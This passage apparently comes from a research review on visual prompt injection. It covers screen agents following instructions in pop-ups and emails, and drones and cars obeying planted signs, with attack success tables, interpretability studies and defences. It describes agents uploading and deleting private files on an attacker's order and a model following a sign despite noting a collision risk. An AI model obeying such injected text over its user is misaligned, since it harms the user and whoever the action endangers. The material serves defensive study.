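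If this weakness is an accident of training, it may disappear as developers teach models to work from screenshots and photographs. Developers can also address it directly by training a model on an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking that determines which instruction to follow when two conflict. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, did this for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Their training set has 7,192 examples, each with a typed system instruction, such as to answer in exactly three paragraphs, and a user request. The request conflicts with the system instruction in half the examples and is compatible with it in the rest. They presented the requests as text, images or a mixture, and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the user unless there was a conflict.

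The training contained no harmful requests, but the researchers tested the models on jailbreaks. The table shows the attack success rate for the 4B model. All the versions except the original also received a prompt with safety rules.

| Version | Request in an image | Request split between image and text | Mirrored request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 29.0% | 11.2% |
| Safety prompt only | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% |
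| Trained on text | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| Trained on images | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Trained on a mixture | 0.0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Images without conflicts | 0.0% | 22.6% | 24.2% |

Training on text carried over only partly to images, and it made the mirrored attack more successful. The last row shows the importance of including conflicts in training. A model that had practised following instructions in images, but never overruling them, remained vulnerable to the two harder attacks. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that training on harmless instructions in images made injections in images more successful. The model trained without conflicts probably also had fewer training examples, which may explain some of the difference.

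The gains were smaller for web agents. On a benchmark of harmful web tasks, mixed training lowered the 8B model's ASR from 26.0% to 18.0%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 24.0%. In some failures, the model identified the conflict in its written reasoning but still complied. The automated judge agreed with human raters on only 80 of 100 sampled responses, so small differences between versions are weak evidence.

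For a robot, the larger problem is that this training gives text in an image the same rank as the user's instructions. The system prompt tells the model to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. That makes sense when users photograph their own requests, but it would give a stranger's note on a door the same standing as an instruction from the robot's owner. The conflicts in the training examples are all between the system and the user, so none involve a third party contradicting the user. The usual hierarchy for text-only models ranks tool results below the user, and camera frames would fit more naturally at that level.

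Ranking every sign below the user would create the opposite problem, because a vehicle told to drive ahead would ignore a notice that the road was closed. A model could instead rank signs last as orders but still treat them as evidence. The notice would then matter because the user presumably doesn't want to hit a barrier, while a sign that only says to turn right would have little influence unless something else in the scene supported it. Training for this would need both examples in which the sign should change the plan and examples in which it should not. Sansoterra and colleagues measured whether their models still completed safe tasks, but not whether the models still heeded a warning that contradicted the user.

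## Evidence from inside the models

A model may ignore a sign because it overlooked it, or because it read the sign but prioritised the user's instructions. Modality laziness is ambiguous because these two cases can't be distinguished from behaviour alone. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the difference in its internal activations. Measuring activations shows only that they correlate with a behaviour, but researchers can test for cause by changing them and running the model again. If the model stops following a sign when a component is removed, that component contributed to the sign's effect, at least on the images tested.

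Most of this research is about models misnaming objects or answering questions wrongly, and very little is about models obeying commands.

### Neurons that respond to words and objects alike

The first findings came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained together to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the label whose list is closest to the picture's.

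Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found individual units in CLIP's image encoder that respond both to pictures of a thing and to text about it. In OpenAI's example, one unit responds to piggy banks and to "$$$", and text that activates this unit can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The researchers called this a typographic attack. They changed the picture, not the unit itself, so the example doesn't prove that this unit caused the mistake. The mistake was also only a classification error, because the text gave CLIP no instruction.

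*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reported similar units further along in the system, inside the language model. These units respond to image content, and changing their activity removed concepts from the model's captions.

### Removing the text-reading heads from CLIP

Each layer of an encoder contains several attention heads that work in parallel. CLIP's encoder also has a class token, an extra position that gathers information from the image patches into a summary of the whole image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that carry information about written words into this summary.

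They first trained simple classifiers to predict, from the class token at each layer, either the object in a picture or a misleading word printed over it. Information about the object built up gradually, whereas information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the encoder. This is a correlation. They then scored each head *h* by how much of its attention to the image went to patches containing text. Averaged over images, the score is:

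$$T_h = \frac{\text{attention from the class token to text patches}}{\text{attention from the class token to all patches}}$$

Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched off each head's contribution to the class token and kept the change if it helped the encoder to name objects despite misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point. The table gives the results for five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. (The original word-reading rates are calculated from the reported drops.)

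| Encoder | Heads removed | Objects named despite a misleading word | Same test, text blurred instead | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

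On three sets of ordinary pictures, accuracy mostly stayed within one point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.7 points. ViT-B's ability to recognise words fell much further, by more than half, a trade-off that Hufe and colleagues accept. ViT-H gained about as much robustness as ViT-B but lost 12 points of reading accuracy instead of 30, so similar gains in robustness can come with different losses in reading accuracy.

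As a defence, the method did worse than software that finds and blurs the text in a picture. It is more valuable as evidence of cause. The researchers also left the heads in place and varied how much attention the heads gave to the image patches. The attacks became more effective as this attention increased and less effective as it decreased, which would not be expected if the heads were merely correlated with the attacks' success.

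Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled images. They broke each head's output into many narrow features and looked at which pictures activated each one. Pictures that activate an object feature tend to look alike, while those that activate a text feature may have nothing in common except writing. Suppressing the heads dominated by text features raised average accuracy across five encoders from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of photographs with misleading notes, compared with 63.7% for Dyslexify. The method beat Dyslexify by four points on a second set and matched it on a third.

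The method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by one point on average and by 2.9 points in the worst case, on the largest encoder. A second version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures, and this reduced the worst loss to 0.4 points. The accuracy test covers only object naming, so it can't show how much reading ability the encoder lost. The second version also responds to the presence of text whether or not the text is deceptive, so a road closure notice would presumably trigger it as readily as a malicious instruction.

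### Locating reading in a full VLM

In a full VLM, some of the language model's attention heads specialise in text within images. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, hid a number or a sentence in pages of text, turned the pages into images and asked two models to retrieve the hidden text. They looked for heads whose strongest attention fell on the correct image patch as the model wrote each part of the answer, and called them optical character recognition (OCR) heads.

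In Qwen2-VL-7B, switching off the 20 highest-scoring heads lowered the model's score on questions about document images from 76.3 to 59.7, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it only to 75.1. Switching off the same highest-scoring heads made little difference on a set of typed questions (58.0 to 56.8), but switching off 20 heads that copy from typed text cut that score to 36.4. These interventions suggest that reading from images and copying from typed text depend on partly different heads.

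*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) instead emphasises what the two skills share. It found overlapping heads in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL and concluded that reading uses general copying machinery. The disagreement may be partly about how to describe the overlap. Baek and colleagues treat an overlap of 0.347 in Qwen2-VL as low, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the total number of distinct heads in the two groups. If the groups were equal in size, about half the heads in each would be shared. The more machinery the two skills share, the harder it will be to stop a model from reading signs without harming its performance on other tasks.

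Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, removed reading from five small VLMs by a different route. They took photographs containing text, painted the text out, and recorded how the language model's internal state *h* changed at each layer. They then found the few directions *v*<sub>i</sub> that accounted for most of this change and deleted them while the model ran:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{text removed}}, \qquad h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

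In Qwen3-VL-4B, deleting five directions in layers 17 to 19, about halfway through the language model, lowered reading accuracy by 56 points but lowered accuracy on a test of spatial relations only from 81.5% to 79.5%. In InternVL3.5-4B, the critical layers were near the start, and deleting a single direction there lowered reading accuracy by 68 points and spatial accuracy from 69.2% to 25.0%. An edit that works well in one model could therefore do serious damage in another. The researchers attribute the difference to how the two designs feed image information into the language model.

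Even in Qwen3-VL-4B, the edit is sensitive to which layers it covers. Extending it by one layer, to layer 20, turned a 4.3-point gain in counting objects into an 18.5-point loss. The counting gains are doubtful because the paper gives both 4.8 and 0.2 points for the same edit at layer 19, but the loss of reading ability is far too large to doubt. Steinberg and Gal propose their method as a way to study and reduce prompt injection, but they tested whether the model could read text, not whether it obeyed instructions.

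### Attention to the image

A simpler approach is to measure how much the language model attends to the image. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) found attention heads that reliably focus on image tokens and cluster in particular layers. However, attention is not the same as influence, so it may not measure how much the model relies on the image. *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes image tokens that receive attention even though they are irrelevant to the question. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) questions whether low attention to the image is a reliable sign that the model is hallucinating.

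When a model attends to the image also matters. According to *HiViS* (2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to the image mostly while processing the user's instruction, and the later stages of its answer depend only weakly on image tokens. If an agent worked the same way, a sign it processed early could shape its plan even if it paid the sign little attention while writing that plan. These findings are correlations, and none involves a model obeying a command.

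A more direct measure comes from *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), which runs the model with and without the image and compares its internal state at each word *t* of the answer:

$$D(t) = \lVert h_t^{\text{with image}} - h_t^{\text{without image}} \rVert$$

A large *D* means that the image changed the model's state a great deal, but the whole image contains much more than a sign. Comparing the same scene with and without the sign, as Steinberg and Gal did for text in general, would isolate the sign's contribution. Even then, the model's state may change as much when it reads a warning but doesn't follow it as when it follows it.

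### The same words, seen and typed

Models follow instructions shown in images less often than typed ones, even when they transcribe them almost perfectly. Some information about whether the words were typed or shown in an image must therefore persist inside the model until it selects a response. It is unclear where the model holds this information. In the system that Lee and colleagues built, the average image token and the average text token became nearly parallel by the late layers, while *HiViS* found image and text tokens poorly aligned in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Neither study compared the same sentence as typed text and as an image.

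In *Cure or Poison?*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) asked three models whether an object was present in a photograph, either by typing the question or by printing it beneath the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was slightly more accurate with the printed question (84.3%) than with the typed one (80.2%). With the printed question, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 55.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 74.4% to 54.0% for InstructBLIP. Both answered "yes" to 99% of the printed questions, although the researchers report that all three models could read them.

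The researchers attribute the two models' failures to their CLIP-type encoders. In 35 of the pictures with printed questions, the final layer of a CLIP encoder concentrated its attention on the patches with text. This is a correlation in one encoder, and the researchers did not alter the attention to see whether LLaVA recovered. They also did not compare the internal representations of the printed and typed questions. The questions were harmless and came from the user, so the failures were wrong answers rather than hijackings.

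A model can also work through a problem differently depending on whether it receives it as text or as an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same problems in both forms and found that answers to the images could be 5 to 19 times shorter because the models skipped their working. On school mathematics problems, InternVL3-8B scored 78.0% with typed text and 42.5% with images, but 87.9% when it first transcribed the image and then solved the typed version in a separate step. GPT-5.2 showed no such gap (95.8% typed, 96.5% as images). This evidence is behavioural, but it suggests that transcribing a sign might also change an agent's plan because the model may reason more about typed words. Whether more reasoning would lead it to obey the sign or to recognise the sign as an attack is a separate question.

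### From misreading an object to obeying an order

A result on CLIP need not hold for an agent. Dyslexify keeps written words out of the class token, but VLMs such as LLaVA also pass the individual image patches to the language model, and Hufe and colleagues warn that the words may still get through that way. Failures may also arise in different parts of the two kinds of model. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) copied internal activity between runs and traced failures in combining text and image to the middle and late layers of generative models and to the final summary and projection stages of CLIP-type encoders.

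The encoder also usually has no access to the user's request, so it cannot determine whether a sign contradicts that request. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) found that misleading text affects a VLM's answer mainly when the text is relevant to the user's question. In the standard design, only the language model receives both the question and the image, so only it can connect them. The training experiment by Zhang and colleagues also points to the language model, since it made three models more likely to follow pictured instructions without changing the vision encoder.

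Lu and colleagues built a defence that needs no access to a model's internals. It makes two versions of the picture, replacing suspect text with different irrelevant words in each, and accepts the new answer only if both versions produce it. In tests on questions about pictures, across four VLMs, it corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that attacks had caused and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong. The rule could backfire for an agent. If a road closure notice were overwritten in both versions, a vehicle would plan to drive ahead both times, and the defence would accept that plan and discard the warning.

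The closest work to an internal study of obedience is on jailbreaks. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) compared a model's internal states when it refused harmful requests with its states when it complied. The two sets of states were clearly separable, and complying answers often contained safety warnings, which suggests that the model had detected the harm but complied anyway. The paper takes the direction from the average refusing state to the average complying state, measures how far an image shifts the model's state along it, and subtracts that shift. This made the models safer, so in this case editing internal states did change whether a model obeyed. But the harmful requests came from the user. A sign that hijacks an agent may give an instruction that is harmless in itself, such as to turn right, and a direction derived from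 responses to harmful requests might not capture its effect.

None of these studies, and no other known study, traces an obeyed sign from the encoder through the language model's plan to an action. The interventions show that particular components carry information about written words and that a model reads less text without them. They don't show which part of the model determines whether an agent that has read a sign correctly follows the sign or the user.

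## Tests of agents that work on screens

A screen agent is a VLM that operates a computer for its user. The harness sends it a screenshot, the model chooses a click or some typing, the harness carries out that action, and a new screenshot shows the result. The cycle repeats until the model considers the task finished or the harness stops it. At step *t*, the model chooses an action *a* on the basis of the user's request *u* and everything it has seen and done so far:

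$$a_t = f(u,\ o_1, a_1,\ o_2, a_2,\ \ldots,\ o_t)$$

In these tests, each *o* is a screenshot, and earlier screenshots stay in the input unless the harness drops them. The tests are closed loops, and a computer is much easier to reset than a robot, so researchers can follow an attack from text on a page to a deleted file.

### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 cases set in imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a Messenger chat and an email inbox. The user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest glasses, a summary of the news or replies to some emails. An attacker's instruction appears as a pop-up on the three websites and as a message or email on the other two platforms. A typical instruction tells the agent to upload a private file and then delete it.

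A *browser-use agent* works only inside a web browser, while a *computer-use agent* can also open local files and run commands. The researchers tested two Claude models as computer-use agents in Anthropic's harness and six models as browser-use agents in an open-source harness.

Each cell below gives the percentage of cases in which the agent attempted the attacker's task, then the percentage in which it completed it.

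| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer use** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 48 / 32 | 59 / 37 | 19 / 17 | 59 / 46 | 38 / 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6 / 4 | 18 / 12 | 1 / 0 | 54 / 51 | 46 / 45 |
| **Browser use** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 96 | 23 / 17 | 42 / 37 |
| GPT-5 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 96 | 80 / 77 | 57 / 50 |
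| GPT-4o | 100 / 88 | 100 / 84 | 95 / 49 | 67 / 60 | 45 / 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 96 | 100 / 84 | 95 / 84 | 87 / 73 | 57 / 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 / 74 | 98 / 86 | 100 / 88 | 63 / 53 | 50 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 / 79 | 100 / 75 | 100 / 82 | 80 / 70 | 57 / 42 |

Three language models read the log of each run and voted on both questions. On 100 logs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the majority vote matched the label for attempts in 98 cases and for completions in 95.

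### Attempted and completed attacks

The attempted rate roughly covers the first three stages of the four-stage formula, in which the agent sees the instruction, reads it and adopts it. Dividing the completed rate by the attempted rate estimates the fourth stage, carrying out the instruction. On the BBC pages, GPT-4o completed 52% of the attacks it attempted, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 96% in the same harness. These ratios are not in the paper. Both models accepted nearly every instruction, so the gap in completed attacks reflects how well they could carry the instructions out. Cao and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens. It accepted the instructions but lacked the skill to complete them.

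An attack can do damage even if the benchmark doesn't count it as completed. If an agent uploads the private file but doesn't delete it, the benchmark records the attack as only attempted, although the attacker now has the file.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a more extreme example from a re-run of VPI-Bench, in which a browser agent with no defence attempted 98.8% of the attacks but completed only 35.1%. Three different warnings in the prompt left attempts at 97% to 98% and completions at 35% to 38%. The agent resisted almost none of the attacks, although the completion rate alone could suggest that it resisted most of them.

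Agents also differ in why they don't attempt an injected instruction. Claude Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognised the attack in 64% of the Booking cases, compared with 17% for Sonnet 3.7. In the email cases, both models recognised fewer than 16% of attacks but attempted fewer than half. They therefore often ignored the instruction without identifying it as an attack, and might attempt it if it were worded differently.

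### The same model in two harnesses

Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the only model that VPI-Bench tested as both a browser-use agent and a computer-use agent. On the three websites, it attempted every attack in browser use and 19% to 59% of them in computer use. On Messenger, it attempted more attacks in computer use (59%) than in browser use (23%), and on email the two rates were about the same.

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates to Anthropic's training against prompt injection and its extra layer of protection in the harness. The training can't explain the difference for Sonnet 3.7, because a model's training is the same in any harness. The extra layer might explain the difference on the websites, but not the reversal on Messenger.

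The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because the test cases differ. The browser-use attacks involve files in Google Drive, while the computer-use attacks involve local files and commands. The samples are small, with 10 browser-use cases and 13 computer-use cases on Messenger, each run three times. For the other models, the effects of harness and model can't be separated. GPT-5 attempted 100% of the Amazon attacks and Sonnet 3.5 attempted 6%, but they ran in different harnesses on different cases, so these rates are weak evidence about which model is more vulnerable.

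Models are easier to compare when they run in the same harness. On the same Amazon cases with the same defences, Sonnet 3.7 attempted eight times as many attacks as Sonnet 3.5. In the browser-use tests, all six models attempted nearly every attack on the three websites, so those results can't distinguish between them. On Messenger, however, their attempt rates ranged from 23% to 87%.

Better evidence on the harness comes from an Anthropic browser test that changed only the safeguards around the models. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The figures are percentages of the attacks each model encountered.

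| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate (ASR) by a factor of five to seven. Without safeguards, the most vulnerable model's ASR was only 1.7 times that of the least vulnerable. The system explanation predicts this pattern. However, all four models come from one developer, which also designed the test, and more recent Claude models differ from each other much more.

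### What the user asked for

The user's request can matter as much as the harness. VPI-Bench's email cases are split evenly between requests to reply to emails and requests to summarise them. There are ten browser-use cases of each kind, each run three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attack in 29 of 30 runs (96.7%) when replying but only 5 of 30 (16.7%) when summarising.

Cao and colleagues attribute this to similarity, since sending a message fits naturally into a task that already involves sending messages. Authority may also play a role, because someone who asks an agent to reply to their emails has, to some extent, asked it to deal with what the senders want. Handling a request for a file could be a legitimate part of replying, but not of writing a summary. Both explanations concern why the agent adopts the instruction, since it had to read the emails for either task.

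Context alone can't explain why the computer-use agents resisted the BBC attacks so well. The researchers use a similar argument here, that summarising the news doesn't require any private files and that pop-ups are unusual on that site. But the browser-use agents were given the same request and also met the attack in a pop-up, and they attempted at least 95% of the attacks.

The attack's position in the task had no consistent effect. On Messenger and email, Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable when the instruction appeared late in the task, while Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable when it appeared in the first screenshot.

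### Pop-ups and ordinary distractions

Research on pop-ups began before VPI-Bench. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025), a test of mobile agents, describes a 2024 study in which hostile pop-ups disrupted agents despite common defensive prompts, and later work in which third-party content misled agents on phones. Unlike a sign on a wall, a pop-up can block the task. In VPI-Bench, agents return to the real website after dealing with the pop-up, so following its instructions may look like the quickest way back to the user's task. That could help explain why browser-use agents did worse on the websites than on Messenger and email, but the attacks on Messenger and email also asked for different things.

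Distractions that aren't hostile can also disrupt agents. *RealGUINoise* (2026) compared seven agents on clean and noisy versions of the same interactive tasks, using 42 kinds of disturbance that can occur on a real interface. The noise lowered task completion and increased unsafe behaviour. It also considerably changed the agents' sequence of actions, even when they finished the task. An attack success rate measured without such a comparison may therefore include some ordinary mistakes.

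*MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents on ten mobile apps, with attacks placed in content that users can post. All five agents were vulnerable, and attacks that looked more realistic were no more likely to succeed. This is some evidence that realism matters little once an agent can read the text. But each test used a single screenshot and a single action, and the study did not measure how often the agents chose the wrong action on screens without attacks.

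How well defences against pop-ups work can also depend on the pages used in the test. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, an undefended computer-use agent fell for the attack with its first click on 71.8% of VPI-Bench's pop-up pages. Four specialised defences reduced this to between 0% and 7.3%. With the same defences, however, the paper's own attack pages still compromised the agent in about 92% of cases. The 92% figure counts completed attacks rather than first clicks, but completing an attack is normally harder.

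### Screenshots and page text

An agent can also read a page as text, either from its HTML code or from its *accessibility tree*, a text outline, used by screen readers, of the page's buttons, links and other elements. According to *LaSM* (2025), a paper on defending against pop-ups, early agents read pages this way, but developers moved towards screenshots because reading the text took a lot of computation and wasn't very flexible.

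Evidence is mixed on whether giving agents an accessibility tree along with a screenshot makes them safer. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) cites work in which agents were more robust with both than with a screenshot alone. A tree might help because it labels a pop-up as a separate element. But Zhang and colleagues found that models follow typed instructions more often than the same instructions in an image, and a tree would present the attacker's words as typed text. The tree could therefore help an agent ignore a harmless advertisement but make it more likely to follow a hostile instruction.

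Although VPI-Bench is named for visual attacks, its instructions appear in the HTML as well as on the visible page. DeepSeek-V3, which accepts only text, attempted every attack on the three websites, so it must have got the instructions from the page's text. Some of the other browser-use agents may have done the same, so the results for browser-use agents can't be treated as evidence about visual sensitivity.

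### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports two tests of screen agents. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and could refine its attacks against them. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, with 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All figures are for models set to reason at length before acting, which Anthropic calls thinking.

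| Model | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, with safeguards | Browser use, no safeguards | Browser use, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
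| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |

The safeguards in the computer-use test are *probes*, which check incoming content for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With both in place, the large differences between models almost disappeared. With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, which is not in the card).

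The models' ranking depends on the test. Mythos 5 was almost as robust as Opus 5 in computer use but far more vulnerable in the browser, where Sonnet 5 was the most robust. The models may handle the two settings differently, but the tests also differ in their attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts. Anthropic chose browser scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, which sets the first factor in the four-stage formula to 1.

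The success rate per attempt can also mislead. If every attempt against Opus 5 in computer use had an independent 0.54% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0054)^{200} = 0.66$$

and the attacker should have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. It broke only one, so all the successes came from a single weak spot, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. For a user whose work resembles that scenario, the average understates the risk.

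Thinking had no consistent effect. It lowered Sonnet 5's rate in the unprotected computer-use test from 6.04% to 2.25%, but raised Opus 4.8's rate in the unprotected browser test from 17.8% to 31.5%. More reasoning seems to help a model recognise an attack in some cases and make it more likely to comply in others.

It is also unclear whether screens are always riskier than other settings. In February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat compared, attacks never succeeded in a coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded on a graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the success rate on the interface reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat describes this as moving the same attack to a different environment, but the coding and computer-use scenarios were separate sets, at least in the July tests. In those tests, Opus 4.8 had nearly identical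 rates in the two settings (7.03% in coding and 7.14% in computer use), and the attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that this model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it presents. Anthropic has since released further models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the July figures don't represent its newest systems.

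### Comparing developers

The Opus 5 card also compares models from several developers on the same 1,130 attacks, which cover coding and other tools as well as screens. The estimated chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even on shared attacks, the test conditions differed. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include them. This could have made the competitors look safer than their models are without safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is also not directly comparable because it was one of the targets in the competition that produced the attacks, so some of them had been developed against it.

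Figures from developers' separate tests are even harder to compare, because each developer chooses the scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts. For Opus 4.6, allowing 200 attempts instead of one raised the figure from 17.8% to 78.6%. Results reported for one model can also include another model's answers. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, the prompt injection results include cases in which a classifier blocked a request and the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, so they describe what users of the product will encounter rather than the new model by itself.

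### Features with little or no direct evidence

Safeguards have the strongest evidence of any interaction feature in these studies, because Anthropic changed them while keeping the models fixed. The user's task also made a large difference, though in only one model and a few email cases. Interface noise changes how agents behave, but *RealGUINoise* doesn't establish that it makes them obey hostile instructions. The effects of confirmation steps, step limits and zoom tools are mostly presumed, since none of these studies varied them separately.

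Confirmation steps require the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes an agent that checks proposed actions and asks for explicit confirmation before high-impact ones, but it doesn't report a measured effect. The benefit would depend on which actions trigger a request and how carefully people read it. Suppose an agent attempts the harmful action in half of all attacks, the system asks about 80% of those actions, and users reject 90% of the requests. The attack success rate falls from 50% to 14%. If users approve most requests out of habit and reject just 40%, it falls only to 34%.

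A step limit should reduce completed attacks more than attempted ones, especially when the attacker's task has several parts. It would also keep the agent from finishing some legitimate tasks. Its effect could be mistaken for robustness, as with the spending limit on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *INFUSE*.

Zooming could increase vulnerability by making small text readable. If a harness shrinks a screenshot to half its width and height, letters 12 pixels high become 6 pixels high. At that size, almost no attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the font-size study. An agent that can zoom would recover the lost detail only if it zoomed in on that part of the screen. An attacker might therefore need larger text or a conspicuous button to get the agent to zoom in there.

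## Tests of robots, drones and vehicles

Text on a computer screen is flat, sharp and viewed straight on. A robot's camera sees a sign from changing distances and angles, sometimes through rain or motion blur, so the robot is less likely to read it than a screen agent would be. A moving robot may also see the same sign many times before it has to act.

### CHAI

In *CHAI* (October 2025, revised February 2026), Burbano and colleagues attacked three agents, each running on either GPT-4o or InternVL2.5 8B. The landing agent had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one in images of a simulated city, and the researchers placed a sign on the crowded roof. The driving agent, DriveLM, answers a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. The researchers added signs to real street photographs to attack it. The tracking agent, CloudTrack, had to find a police car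 from a drone. It uses a detector to pick out the cars in view and the VLM to decide which one fits the description. The researchers put text on an ordinary car.

For each agent, the researchers searched for wording and colours that worked across many images. In simulation, they report attack success rates of up to 72.8% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for tracking. However, the detailed results for tracking show only 92.0% on GPT-4o and 92.5% on InternVL, so the 95.5% figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper.

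At the SaTML conference in 2026, Burbano and colleagues presented results for images not used in the search and for printed signs in front of a small robotic car. The car's VLM used images from the front camera to decide whether to continue or stop. The ASR on the car was at least 87% for GPT-4o but much lower for InternVL.

InternVL also made more mistakes when there was no sign at all. If *b* is the rate at which a model makes the attacker's preferred choice without a sign, the share of its other decisions that the sign overturns is roughly

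$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR} - b}{1 - b}$$

This assumes that the sign never corrects a mistake. The "overturned" columns below use this formula and are not in the paper.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign → sign | Overturned | InternVL, no sign → sign | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, unseen images | 0% → 71.4% | 71% | 21.9% → 52.2% | 39% |
| Tracking, unseen images | 0% → 91.0% | 91% | 15.0% → 66.5% | 61% |
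| Driving, unseen images | 2.1% → 81.9% | 82% | 33.1% → 51.3% | 27% |
| Car, sign on another vehicle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 87% | 17.4% → 54.3% | 45% |
| Car, sign nearby | 4.3% → 92.5% | 92% | 17.4% → 42.1% | 30% |

InternVL appears a little over half as vulnerable as GPT-4o in driving based on the raw rates, but is about a third as vulnerable after the correction.

The signs also transferred better to unseen images on GPT-4o than on InternVL. GPT-4o's attack success rate on unseen images was within 1.5 points of its rate on the original images in all three tasks, while InternVL's fell by 26 points in tracking and 14 in landing. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition, which is plausible and fits the capability explanation. But the two models were equally vulnerable in tracking on the original images, so the search may instead have found signs that suited how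 InternVL handled those particular images.

#### Signs that describe rather than command

GPT-4o's explanations on the robotic car suggest that it could both read the sign and see the danger. In one example, it correctly transcribed the sign on the other vehicle and noted that moving forward might cause a collision. It then took the sign to mean that moving forward was safe. A model's stated reasons are not always its real ones, but here it seems to have failed by adopting the sign's instruction.

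Several of the signs in the paper's examples make false claims instead of giving orders. The text on the ordinary car identified it as a police car, and one of the landing signs described the dangerous roof as safe. People recognise police cars largely by their lettering, so a model that ignored it would do the tracking task badly. Training a model to refuse orders from strangers might also do little against these attacks, because they target what the agent believes.

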